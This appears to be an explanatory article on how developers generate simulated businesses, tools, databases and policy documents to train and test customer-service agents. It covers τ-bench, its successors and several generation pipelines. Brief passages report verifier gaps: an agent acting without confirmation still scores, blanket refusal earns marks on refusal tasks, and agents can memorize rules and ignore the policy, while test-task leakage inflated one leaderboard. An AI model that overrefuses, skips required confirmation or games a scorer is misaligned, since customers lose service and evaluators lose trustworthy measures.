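# Procedurally generated domains and randomized policy documents for agent training

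## Agents that work under an operator's written rules

A customer-service agent is a language model that handles a customer's request over several turns. It writes messages to the customer and calls tools, which are software functions that look up or change the business's records. The business that deploys the agent, called its operator, sets rules on matters such as how long a customer has to return a purchase, which tickets qualify for a refund, and when the agent must hand the case to a person. Operators put these rules in a policy document, which the agent receives as text before the conversation starts.

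These rules differ between operators, and an operator can change them at short notice. A model that has learned from many shops to expect a thirty-day return window must still apply a fourteen-day window if its policy document sets one. Developers therefore care more about whether an agent can follow any policy document it is given than whether it knows a particular set of rules. To train and test this skill, they build simulated businesses called domains, each with a database, a set of tools and a policy document. The environment is the software that runs a domain. It executes the agent's tool calls, updates the database and returns the results.

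### One episode from start to finish

Most of this research uses the format from *τ-bench*, a test that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. A task consists of a single customer request, a starting database and a way to score the outcome. An episode is one complete attempt at a task.

Before the customer's first message, the agent has a policy document and a list of tool schemas. One rule in the policy is that a customer may return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. The schemas are machine-readable descriptions that give each tool's name, its arguments and their types. The tool for returns, for instance, takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method. The agent can see the database only through these tools.

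A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent never sees. In this task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do either the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

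A competent agent finds her account, opens the order and looks up the prices of the other beds and chairs. Because the rules allow a return or an exchange on the order but not both, it tells her that the two options are worth $54.04 and $41.64. After she agrees, it calls the return tool, and the database marks the order as return requested. The simulated customer sends a stop signal, and the episode ends.

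The verifier, a short piece of code, then computes the score by making two checks, each worth 0 or 1, and multiplying the results. The final database must be identical to the one that the correct actions produce, and the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may otherwise word its messages however it likes and look up as much as it likes. Comparing the result with a single database works because Yao and colleagues wrote every customer's instructions so that only one final database is correct under the policy.

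The method is quick and objective, but it leaves gaps. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that processed the return without asking Mei Davis to confirm would break the policy and still score 1. Refusals are a larger gap. The *τ²-Bench* results page from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, describes an airline task in which a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket that she bought more than 24 hours ago without insurance. The rules do not allow it, so the correct database is the unchanged one. GPT-4o mini cancelled the ticket in one run and refused in another. The refusal earned full marks, but an agent that refused every customer would also earn full marks on this task. An agent can also make the right changes and still fail. In another task, the same model made five correct changes to bookings but told the customer she had saved $14,965 when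 the figure was $23,553, and it scored 0.

Rules also differ in whether the tools enforce them. If the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and the agent can correct itself. But the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags, even though the airline's free bag allowance depends on membership tier and cabin. For rules that the tools don't enforce, the policy document is the agent's only source for the right answer.

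If the retailer changed one sentence of its policy to allow one return and one exchange per order, the correct final database would be different, even if Mei Davis had the same order and typed the same words. The agent could learn this only from the policy document.

### τ-bench and its successors

The original τ-bench has a retail and an airline domain. People designed the database layout, tools and rules by hand, and a language model wrote code to fill the databases. Making each task unambiguous was the slow part and took repeated trial runs and rewriting. Every retail task went through more than 40 trials with one model.

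*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept both domains and added a telecom domain, in which the customer has tools too. The agent can switch on roaming for a phone line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. When Barres and colleagues removed the customer and gave the agent all the tools, GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini scored 25 points higher.

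They also used a program to generate the telecom tasks. Each elementary fault comes with a function that creates it, one or more calls that repair it, and a check that the repair has worked. Combining faults from 15 groups gives 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

Both benchmarks report pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If c of an agent's n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of c. With k = 1 this is the ordinary success rate. An agent that succeeds in six attempts out of eight has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of about 54% and a pass^4 of about 21%. The measure is deliberately harsher than pass@k, which is common in code generation and counts a task as solved if any one of k attempts works. A customer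 whose ticket the agent wrongly cancels can't discard that attempt the way a programmer can discard bad code. In 2024 GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was under 25%.

Average scores have risen a lot since then. The table compares GPT-4.1's results at the launch of τ²-bench with the highest recent ones. The recent retail and telecom scores are Claude Opus 4.6's, taken from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* and *Tau2 Telecom* pages, which collect results for many models. The recent airline score is Claude Fable 5's, from OpenRouter's run of 29 October 2026.

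| Domain | Database | Tools | Tasks | GPT-4.1, June 2025 | Highest recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 13 | 115 | 74% | 91.9% |
| Airline | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 12 | 50 | 56% | 79.9% |
| Telecom | 4 customers, 9 lines, 5 plans | 13 for the agent, 30 for the customer | 114 | 34% | 99.3% |

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable, because they depend partly on which model plays the customer. Even so, Telecom scores are close to the ceiling. On OpenRouter's Airline leaderboard, the small model Qwen3.5-9B scores 71.1% and GPT-6 Astra scores 68.0%, which is hard to accept as a ranking of general ability. OpenRouter runs the test to compare the providers that host a model, and warns that refusal tasks raise the scores of overly cautious agents.

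Faulty tasks also explain some of the failures in the airline domain. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, from a university leaderboard for agents, lists 24 of the 50 original tasks as having known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions in the policy. But faulty tasks cannot explain all the failures, because GPT-5.5 scores 79.5% on the remaining 26 tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page.

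Sierra released a successor, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. It corrects the three older domains and adds a banking domain, where the rules are scattered over 698 documents that the agent has to search. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the banking tasks. It solved about 40% when given exactly the documents it needed, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced telecom with banking in its composite index that June to better separate the strongest models, and by September it had replaced banking too.

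Three other benchmarks recur in work on agent training. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) began as a test of whether a model writes the right function call for one complete request. Its multi-turn part spreads the request over several messages and checks the state of the simulated systems. ACEBench has an agent category, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes as multi-step work with a user in settings such as flight booking, food delivery and finance. In AppWorld, the agent runs a person's errands by writing code that uses simulated everyday apps, and tests check the apps' final state to determine whether it succeeded.

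### Training on episodes, and what a fixed rulebook teaches

Developers train agents on episodes in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a strong model works through many tasks, the developers keep the episodes that pass the verifier, and the model in training learns to reproduce them. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, train the model to produce only the agent's tool calls and replies, with the customer's messages and the tool results as context. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts the tasks itself, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt usually gets a single score at the end, often just 0 or 1. The model learns little from a task it always solves or never solves, because every attempt gets the same score. The technical overview *Environment Scaling for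 Agentic RL* describes the usual order, which is SFT until the model formats its tool calls properly and solves at least some tasks, and then RL.

RL training uses up tasks quickly, and a benchmark offers only a few dozen to a few hundred. That shortage is fairly easy to fix, as the 2,285 telecom combinations show. The shortage of policy documents is more serious. All of those combinations fall under one telecom policy, and a developer who trained on every domain in τ²-bench would have only three policy documents.

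An agent that trains on thousands of airline episodes meets the airline's 24-hour limit on free cancellation in every one. It can get a full score by looking up the limit in the document, or by memorizing it and ignoring the document. The verifier scores both the same, so training doesn't favour reading. The difference appears only when an operator with a 48-hour limit deploys the agent, and a test on new customers of the old airline would never reveal it.

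Agents can complete some retail tasks without reading the policy, even if they have not trained on the domain. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because most of the shop's rules are easy to guess. On the airline tasks, whose rules include arbitrary tables of tiers and cabins, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo fell only from 10.8% to 9.6% on the airline tasks, apparently because it could not use the rules even when it had them. A high retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent reads its instructions, and even weaker evidence if the model has trained on the retail domain.

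Leakage of test tasks is a cruder form of the problem. In December 2025, Princeton's team withdrew results from the Princeton HAL leaderboard for *TAU-bench Airline* because the worked examples built into one agent included tasks from the test. Keeping test tasks out of training prevents this, but doesn't help when training and test share a rulebook.

### New domains and new rules

Developers can respond by generating more domains or by varying the rules within a domain. These approaches put different demands on the agent, although people often group them together as ways to diversify environments.

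Fang and colleagues generated over 1,000 domains by collecting more than 30,000 programming interfaces and grouping them by how well their parameters fit together. Each domain has its own database layout and tools written as working code. Training across these domains gives an agent practice with unfamiliar tools and records, and makes the rules harder to memorize. But if each domain keeps one fixed set of rules, an agent with enough capacity could in principle still memorize every set and recognize from the tool names which one applies.

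Rule randomization prevents an agent from relying on memory of earlier episodes to decide what to do. The database and tools stay the same, but the return window, the fee or the order of required steps changes between episodes, and the correct outcome changes with it. However, an agent trained only on a hundred versions of one airline's rules has had no practice with a bank's tools. An operator who deploys an agent in an unfamiliar business needs it to follow new rules and use new tools.

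The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the rules built into software with an operator's written policy. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three things that developers can multiply: recorded attempts, tasks within a fixed environment, and environments with different "executable rule-sets". They argue that only the last prepares agents for unfamiliar worlds. Their rule-sets cover which actions exist, what those actions do and what the agent observes, but not the operator's written policy. If a refund window appears only in the policy document and the verifier, developers can change it without changing the software. Under the paper's definitions, the result is most naturally a new task, with a different constraint, in the same environment. If the refund tool also enforces the window, the same edit produces a new environment.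 A paper can therefore report many environments or tasks without showing whether the agent was given the same business under two sets of rules.

Most published pipelines generate domains, and few vary the rules within one. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* compares ten systems by their starting material, which includes code repositories, tool documentation, scenario ideas and web pages. None of the ten starts from a policy document whose rules vary. One plausible reason is that varying the rules takes more work. A new domain can be generated with a single consistent rulebook and matching answers, but when a rule changes in an existing domain, the developer must recompute the correct outcome of every task it affects and sometimes rewrite the tools.

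## Generating the businesses, their databases and their tools

To generate a domain, a developer needs a database layout, records to fill it, tools that read and change those records, and a way to check that it all works. Language models now write most of this. The example of a small bicycle-rental firm shows how the parts depend on one another.

### A bicycle-rental firm

The firm keeps three tables:

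| Table | Columns | Sample record |
|---|---|---|
| customers | customer_id, name, membership | C2, Ana Ruiz, plus |
| bikes | bike_id, type, hourly_rate, status | B7, city, $6, available |
| rentals | rental_id, customer_id, bike_id, start_time, end_time, charge | R31, C5, B4, 10:00, empty, empty |

It has four tools. `find_bikes` and `get_customer` only read the database, while `start_rental` and `end_rental` also write to it. Fang and colleagues build on this distinction by treating every tool call, in any business, as either a read or a write on a database.

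When the agent calls `start_rental` for customer C2 and bike B7, the code checks that C2 exists and that B7 is available, adds a row to the rentals table and changes B7's status to rented. If the agent then calls `find_bikes`, B7 no longer appears. When the agent later calls `end_rental`, the code records the time, multiplies the hours by the hourly rate to get the charge ($18 for three hours on B7) and makes the bike available again.

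The database must contain the records that customers' requests will involve. Nobody can return a bike unless the rentals table contains an open rental, and a developer can't test how an agent handles a broken bike unless one of the bikes is in repair. The columns in the tables also limit which rules the firm can have. A discount for plus members requires a membership column, and free cancellation within fifteen minutes requires the start time. A developer who plans to vary the rules later must store the facts those rules will depend on.

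### Where the businesses come from

Asking a language model directly for a large set of tools works badly. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT-5 Pro often responded with trivial tools, such as one that deletes a document. Most pipelines therefore start from more specific material.

Fang and colleagues' pipeline, AgentScaler, starts with existing tools and derives the businesses from them. The tools are programming interfaces from two research collections, ToolBench and API-Gen, and from an internal repository at Alibaba. After removing poor entries, Fang and colleagues converted each tool's parameter list into a vector, a row of numbers, so that similarly worded lists had similar values. They linked two tools when the cosine similarity of their vectors, a measure of how closely the vectors point in the same direction, passed a threshold.

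Louvain community detection, a standard algorithm for finding groups with many links inside and few between them, then splits the network. It starts with each tool in its own group and moves tools into neighbouring groups when doing so increases the number of links within groups relative to what chance would produce. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. Each final group becomes a domain, and the parameters of its tools determine its database layout. A tool that starts a scooter hire and a tool that checks a bicycle's status might land in the same group because both ask for a vehicle number.

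Shared parameters are a crude sign that two tools are linked, since both can take a customer number as input without either needing the other's output. Fang and colleagues therefore had a language model examine each pair of tools within a domain and correct the links. To check realism, they compared the databases and code that the method generated for τ-bench's own domains with the official versions and found them highly consistent. This evidence is weakened by the fact that τ-bench's code was already public, so the model that wrote the new code may have been trained on it.

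Existing tasks can serve as seeds too. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) started from two published sets of tool-use tasks, API-Bank and ToolACE. A language model selected the tasks that presuppose a system with stored records, then inferred the business behind each one. For example, a request to extend a bike rental implies a rental firm that records who has which bike. Song and colleagues removed near-duplicate descriptions and ended up with 191 working domains.

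Agent World Model needs much less material. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, gave a language model 100 seed names and had it describe new apps and websites. They kept services whose users create, change and delete records, and dropped those that mostly display content, such as news sites. They also removed near-duplicates and capped the most common categories to keep a few types from dominating the collection. This left 1,000 scenarios.

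*AGENTMERCURY* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) starts from a description of a business situation in a particular industry and country. Its pipeline first defines the company's identity and then the separate software services it uses, such as a customer database, billing and email. The bicycle firm's rentals and invoices would sit in different systems, and an agent would have to keep the two consistent.

### What the model writes, and in what order

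| Pipeline | Starting material | What it produces, in order | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler | Over 30,000 programming interfaces | Tool groups, database layout, Python tools, records | A language model re-examines the links between tools |
| EnvScaler | Published tool-use tasks | Description, layout and rules, tools in one Python file, records | 100 test calls, of which 85% must behave correctly |
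| Agent World Model | 100 seed names | Ten tasks, layout, records, tool schemas, Python tools | Each part must run, with up to five rounds of repair |
| AgentMercury | Business scenarios | Company, services, layout, records, rules across services | Structural validators |

What a domain contains depends partly on when its tasks are written. Agent World Model writes ten tasks before anything else. The language model then adds a table or a tool only if one of the tasks needs it, and creates records that make every task possible from the start. This avoids impossible tasks, but the domain contains little that the tasks don't need. If none of the bicycle firm's ten tasks mentioned membership, the database would probably have no membership column, and a developer could not later add a rule about plus members without rebuilding part of the domain. EnvScaler and AgentMercury build the business first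 and then write tasks for it, so they can keep adding tasks to the same business.

Wang and colleagues' language model also writes all the tool schemas before it writes any tool code. The code for one domain averages almost 2,000 lines, and in pilot runs some domains needed over 3,000, which the model struggled to produce without a plan. An average domain has 18.5 tables, 35 tools and 129 records, far fewer records than τ-bench's retail domain. Generating 100 domains with GPT-5 cost about $57, and the tool schemas were the most expensive part.

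In EnvScaler, the language model plans the rules of the business together with its database layout. The agent receives these rules in its documentation, and the model also receives them when it writes the code for each tool. A rule that a customer may rent only one bike at a time could therefore appear in the documentation and also be enforced by `start_rental`, which would reject a second rental. An agent that ignored the documentation would still learn the rule from the error message.

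AgentMercury deliberately includes rules that should hold across a company's systems but that no tool enforces. Jeong and Yoon call these rules invariants. The bicycle firm, for example, might require a late-fee invoice in the billing system whenever a customer returns a bike over an hour late. Ending the rental would not create the invoice, so the agent would have to find the rule in the company's documents and create the invoice itself. A hidden database check would then determine whether the invoice exists. No tool enforces the bag allowance in τ-bench's airline either.

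AgentMercury's tools vary less than its businesses. All domains share ten tools for employee records, email and Slack, and each further kind of record adds four tools to search, list, get and update those records. A bicycle firm built this way would have no `end_rental` tool to calculate the charge, so the agent would have to work out the amount and write it into the record.

### Faults in the generated software

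The simplest check is to run the code. Agent World Model runs the database layout, the sample records and the tool code as it generates them, and returns any error message to the language model to correct. About one in eight first attempts failed at each step, and each part needed about 1.1 attempts on average. If the failures were independent, about a third of domains would have needed at least one repair. To limit costs, Wang and colleagues allowed up to 10% errors at each stage, so some faults remain in the finished collection.

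Code can also run without errors and still do the wrong thing. If `end_rental` forgot to make the bike available again, `find_bikes` would no longer list any bike that had been returned. An agent could then fail a task for correctly reporting that no bikes were free. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6% of Agent World Model's tasks, and its failures may be due to bugs like this as well as to hard tasks. Wang and colleagues' verifier has a separate verdict for failures caused by the environment.

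Song and colleagues look for such faults with two language models. The first is given the current records and the tool schemas but not the code, and it makes some calls that should succeed and others that should fail, such as renting a bike that is in repair. The second is given the code, the returned result and the changes to the records, and it judges whether the tool behaved correctly. After 100 calls, they discard any domain that scores below 0.85, so a domain can pass even if 15 of the calls went wrong. Ordinary use would probably trigger fewer faults, because the test includes deliberately awkward calls, but the score also depends on how well the second model interprets the code.

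The hardest faults for AgentMercury involve several services. For example, a rule that connects rentals to billing needs its trigger in the rental system and its required result in the billing system. Models often put both in the same service, which produces a plausible specification that doesn't test coordination. When Jeong and Yoon asked GPT-5.4 to build domains from 30 business briefs, it made this mistake in 10.

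### Training a model to build domains

Jeong and Yoon used those 30 briefs to test whether a model can learn to build a whole domain. The briefs were held out from training but came from the same mix of countries and industries as the domain collection. A domain counted as a success only if it passed all 12 structural validators.

The open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded on one of the 30 briefs and often produced incomplete or wrongly formatted output. Jeong and Yoon then fine-tuned it on 29,823 examples from AgentMercury's construction traces, which record the intermediate steps of building domains. In some examples, the model had to turn a brief into a complete domain. In others, it had to complete a half-built domain, predict the change that an instruction called for, or repair a damaged domain using a validator's error messages.

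After this training the model succeeded on 25 of the 30 briefs (83.3%). With so few briefs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 93%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored 83.3% without special training, and GPT-5.4 scored 66.7%. Jeong and Yoon mention a fifth commercial model and a top score of 90% in their text, but neither appears in their results table.

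When Jeong and Yoon added a summary of the structural requirements and a worked example to the prompt, the untrained model's pass rate rose from 3.3% to 20%, but the fine-tuned model's fell from 83.3% to 10%. Of the fine-tuned model's 30 attempts with the longer prompt, 27 failed the check on rules across services. Jeong and Yoon think the extra instructions interfered with a procedure the model had already learned. If so, the procedure depends heavily on the form of prompt used in training. The validators check only whether a domain is well formed, so the 83.3% pass rate does not show that agents would learn much from the domains the model builds.

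### RandomWorld: tools without a database

RandomWorld, the system in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025), uses no database. It creates tools by randomly combining types of data. The 73 base types are narrower than "text" or "number" and include movie titles, hotel ratings, prices and month names. Each has a description, a generator and a recognizer, which tests whether a given value belongs to the type. The price generator, for example, draws a number between 1 and 5,000 with two decimal places.

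The types form a hierarchy. Every actor's name is also a person's name, and every person's name is a string of text, so a tool that accepts a person's name will accept an actor's. In symbols, A ≤ B means that a value of type A can go wherever a tool expects type B. Sullivan and colleagues extend the relation to compound types:

- A list of A counts as a list of C if A ≤ C.
- A union of A and B, meaning a value that may be either, counts as C only if both A ≤ C and B ≤ C.
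- A dictionary, which maps keys to values, can replace another if it accepts at least the same keys and returns values of the same type or a narrower one.

To make a tool, RandomWorld draws input and output types at random, for instance a company name as input and a stock symbol as output. GPT-4o then writes a name and description and rates the tool's plausibility from 1 to 5. Sullivan and colleagues discard anything below 4, which removes about 89% of candidates. A tool that remains uses the recognizer to check the input, draws an output from the generator instead of looking up the actual stock symbol, and stores the pair so that the same input gives the same output for the rest of the task.

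RandomWorld builds a task backwards from a sequence of tool calls:

1. It draws the types of the values that the user will supply, and a length between two and eight calls.
2. It draws a tool whose inputs all match values that are already available, and adds the tool's outputs to the available values.
3. It repeats this until the sequence has the chosen length. The output of the last call is the answer.
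4. It removes every call that contributes nothing to the answer, directly or indirectly, and draws replacements until every call matters.

The calls need not form a single chain. For example, one call can add the prices of two products that the agent looked up separately. GPT-4o then writes the user's instruction without seeing any tool outputs, and Sullivan and colleagues keep the task only if GPT-4o can solve it with some extra help. About 60% of candidates pass, but they acknowledge that this filter may also remove the hardest good tasks. Generating all the data cost about $150.

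The types guarantee that the tools fit together, but not that the results make sense. In one task, the agent has to get a recipe based on the year of a recent tweet from a city known for Afghan food, then subtract that year from the recipe's rating. The tools return Madison as the city and a tweet dated 2041, but the year tool extracts 2011 from that tweet, which makes the correct answer −2008.6.

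An agent's actions can't change anything in RandomWorld. If an agent looked up bike B7, rented it and looked it up again, it would get the same status both times, because the system stores its answer to each input and reuses it. An operator's rules usually depend on facts that several tools share and that the agent's actions change, such as whether a customer has already returned an order. RandomWorld can teach an agent to pass the output of one call to the next, but it doesn't simulate a business to which such rules could apply.

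Sullivan and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,000 of these tasks, which used 550 generated tools and six handwritten calculator tools. They trained each model once with SFT and once with RL. The RL method, GRPO, runs the model on each task eight times and reinforces the attempts that score better than the others.

They then tested the models on 276 new RandomWorld tasks with 75 held-out tools, and on two outside benchmarks. ToolQA asks questions that require database searches and other tools. NESTFUL asks for nested sequences of function calls in mathematics and coding. All figures are percentages:

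| Model | RandomWorld | ToolQA easy | ToolQA hard | NESTFUL functions (F1) | NESTFUL parameters (F1) | NESTFUL calls correct | NESTFUL full sequence | NESTFUL final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 48.3 | 23.6 | 1.5 | 53 | 38 | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Llama, RL | 72.1 | 25.1 | 2.3 | 89 | 62 | 22 | 17 | 10 |
| Llama, SFT | 85.5 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 61 | 36 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| ToolACE-8B | 17.0 | 20.6 | 4.6 | 51 | 27 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
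| Qwen, untrained | 10.9 | 25.8 | 1.1 | 90 | 66 | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| Qwen, RL | 53.6 | 24.3 | 6.3 | 92 | 69 | 28 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen, SFT | 71.4 | 30.7 | 1.9 | 96 | 71 | 28 | 22 | 32 |
| Hammer2.0-7B | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 61 | 46 | 31 | 25 | 34 |

F1 combines the share of chosen functions or parameters that were correct with the share of correct ones that the model chose. Other teams made ToolACE-8B and Hammer2.0-7B by fine-tuning the same two base models on tool-use data.

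Training greatly improved performance with the held-out tools, but those tools use the same types and format as the training tools. Results on the outside benchmarks were mixed. Qwen with SFT improved on every measure and set new records for choosing functions and parameters on NESTFUL, although untrained Qwen was already close. Its share of correct final answers rose by only four points. Llama's share fell from 16% to 10% with RL and to 4% with SFT. The NESTFUL scores for the untrained models come from the benchmark's paper, so differences of a point or two may reflect the test set-up rather than the training.

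Sullivan and colleagues also trained Qwen with RL on smaller amounts of data:

| Tools | Tasks | RandomWorld | ToolQA easy | ToolQA hard | NESTFUL final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 29.7 | 24.6 | 5.9 | 29 |
| 100% | 25% | 34.8 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 29 |
| 25% | 100% | 52.9 | 23.1 | 7.3 | 30 |
| 100% | 100% | 53.6 | 24.3 | 6.3 | 30 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks raised the RandomWorld score by 19 points when all the tools were used. Quadrupling the number of tools added five points with few tasks and less than one point with many. Outside RandomWorld, the differences were tiny and didn't correspond to the amount of data. NESTFUL's other measures moved by at most one point. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that performance on downstream benchmarks grows with the amount of generated data, but their results support this only for RandomWorld's own test.

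### Code or a language model behind the tools

A developer can also skip writing the tool code and have a language model generate each tool response during the episode. The bicycle firm would then consist of four tool descriptions and some notes on its current state. When the agent called `find_bikes`, the language model would use the notes to generate a plausible list.

Castellani and colleagues simulate tools instead of coding them because this makes new tools easy to create. A language model divides a field such as finance into subfields, proposes typical tasks for each and then describes tools for those tasks. Filtering left 73,883 tools. They argue that coded domains limit developers mostly to tools that create, read, update and delete records. But one of their example tools prices stock options with the Black–Scholes formula, which a short program can calculate exactly. Simulation has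 a clearer advantage for tools whose outputs are hard to calculate, such as one that rewrites a message in a different tone.

When the simulator receives a call, ordinary code checks that the required arguments are present and have the right types. A language model then checks subtler conditions, such as whether a start date falls before an end date. If the call is valid, the language model writes a response that should agree with the notes on the current state.

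Castellani and colleagues checked 200 of the simulator's responses by hand and found 94% correct. A further 498 calls had known answers in the notes, and the simulator got 98% of those right. They also compared the simulator with working code from the benchmark ACEBench, and the two matched in 151 of 161 calls (94%). Most mismatches arose because the two systems ran their checks in a different order, for instance verifying a login before or after the arguments.

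Even a small error rate adds up over an episode. If each response has a 6% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all ten responses in a ten-call episode are correct is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. The other 46% of episodes contain at least one wrong response, and over twenty calls that share rises to 71%. At the 98% accuracy for calls with known answers, the share would be 18% over ten calls.

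The errors are probably not independent. All ten mismatches with ACEBench came from six of the 20 tools, so errors may be concentrated in the episodes that rely on those tools. This would put the share of affected episodes below 46%. However, Castellani and colleagues tested calls one at a time. In a real episode, each response must also agree with everything the simulator has already invented, which may become harder as the episode gets longer. Castellani and colleagues suggest having another language model check each response and request a new one if it finds a mistake. The checking model judged 680 of 698 test cases correctly, but it would add another model call to every tool call.

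Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, go further and simulate τ-bench's airline and retail domains without their databases. The simulator in their system, Simia, receives the tool descriptions, the required response format and one example episode. In one case, the agent requested the profile of user nina_cho_7712, which was not in the example, and the simulator invented one with a birth date, a credit card and a regular membership. The airline's bag allowance depends on membership, so an invented membership level can determine the correct outcome of a booking.

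For SFT, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 and o4-mini write entire episodes, including the customer's messages, the agent's actions and the tool results. They expanded about 5,000 example episodes into 90,000. Qwen3-8B averaged 23.8% on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks without training, 35.7% after training on the examples alone and 49.3% after training on the simulated episodes. RL with o4-mini as the simulator raised the average to 51.0%. Simulated experience can therefore be useful despite its errors. But the example episodes came from a dataset modelled on τ-bench's two domains, so the gains are little evidence of how well the training would work for unfamiliar businesses or rules.

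Castellani and colleagues also found that training on simulated episodes improved small Qwen3 models on tests that included real programming interfaces. They compared each model only with itself before this training, so we can't tell how much better it might have done with error-free tools.

Inconsistency does more harm in RL because GRPO compares attempts with one another, which is fair only if every attempt faces the same business. When code runs the business, all eight attempts find the same bikes at the same prices, and even a bug affects them all in the same way. An LLM simulator could list bike B7 as available in one attempt and in repair in another, and training would then reward luck. In Simia's RL set-up, o4-mini also decides whether each attempt succeeded, and there is no independent database to check it against.

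Coded tools also take less compute to run than a simulator. Wang and colleagues use 1,024 copies of their domains at each training step, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed 8.5 steps for an average task. At that rate, a simulator would have to handle roughly 8,700 calls per training step, while coded tools need only run a database operation for each call.

The choice also affects how easily a developer can change a rule that the tools apply. In a simulated bicycle firm, the developer could add a late fee by writing one sentence in the simulator's prompt, but the simulator might apply it incorrectly in some episodes. In a coded firm, the developer has to change the fee in `end_rental`, and the tool then charges the right amount every time.

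## Writing policy documents that match the tools and data

Suppose a language model writes these rules for the bicycle-rental firm:

- Customers under 18 may not rent an electric bike.
- Plus members get 10% off any rental longer than four hours.
- A customer may have only one open rental at a time.
- An adult may rent up to four bikes for a family.

A real firm might have any of these rules, but an agent couldn't follow them here. The customers table doesn't record ages. It does record membership, but `end_rental` calculates the charge and has no argument for a discount, so the agent can't apply one even when it knows a customer qualifies. The last two rules contradict each other whenever a parent asks for a second bike.

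Faults like these make policy documents harder to generate than tools. Running a tool's code exposes many of its faults, but a policy document can't be run. Each rule also has to agree with the columns, the tools and every other rule, and twenty rules make 190 pairs that might conflict. An undetected bad rule distorts training. If the verifier was written on the assumption that a parent may take four bikes, an agent fails the task for obeying the document's one-rental limit.

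### How AgentSkiller writes and checks its rules

*AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the search company Baidu and three universities that tries to prevent such faults. The pipeline expands 15 seed industries into 300 topics and builds each business in a fixed order. It defines the record types, defines the tools, fills the database, writes the policy document and then writes the tool code. One language model, such as GPT-5.2, writes the plans and policies, and another, such as Claude Opus, writes the code.

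When the policy step begins, every tool has a name and arguments but no code. The language model writes four kinds of rule for each tool. For the bicycle firm's `start_rental`, they might look like this:

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What must be true before the call | The customer has logged in |
| Input validation | What form the arguments must take | A bike number is a B followed by digits |
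| Permission outcomes | Which facts lead to approval or refusal | Permitted if the bike is available, otherwise rejected |
| Side effects | What changes after a successful call | A new row in rentals, and the bike's status becomes rented |

The policy document is closer to a specification for programmers than to the instructions an airline gives its staff. Machine-readable markers around each tool's rules let later pipeline steps find those rules, and the agent receives them in ordinary language.

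Language models often write rules that depend on data that doesn't exist. Sun and colleagues give the example of a rule that checks a customer's `premium_status` when the database has no such column. To prevent this, they impose a "closed-world constraint". The pipeline first summarizes the database, listing each column with its type and the values or range it contains. The model that writes the policy receives this summary and may not refer to any column or relationship outside it. In the bicycle firm example, the constraint would rule out the age limit for electric bikes.

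AgentSkiller's database layout restricts the rules further. Every table that records an interaction, such as a rental, must refer to the main user and may not refer to another interaction table. A table of late-fee invoices could therefore name the customer and the bike but not the rental. A rule allowing one late fee per rental would be hard to state, because the customer might have rented the same bike twice.

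A language model can invent columns even when told not to, so Sun and colleagues have a second model, the policy auditor, compare the finished document with the database layout. The auditor also looks for rules that depend on today's real date. Each domain has its own fixed date, since otherwise a customer who was inside a 30-day return window when the developer created the task might be outside it when training started. When the auditor finds a violation, it writes a search-and-replace patch that leaves the rest of the document unchanged.

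Sun and colleagues don't report how often the auditor, a language model, misses a violation. A program could check column names more reliably if each rule listed the columns it used. Both kinds of violation they name are mismatches between a rule and the data. The conflict between the one-rental limit and the family rule involves no missing column or wrong date, so the auditor could easily leave it in place.

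### Turning the policy into code

The discount for plus members would cause no trouble in AgentSkiller, because the policy would be written before the code for `end_rental`. The policy would list the discount among the tool's side effects, and the coding model would include it in the calculation. Writing the rules first prevents many cases in which an agent has no way to obey a rule.

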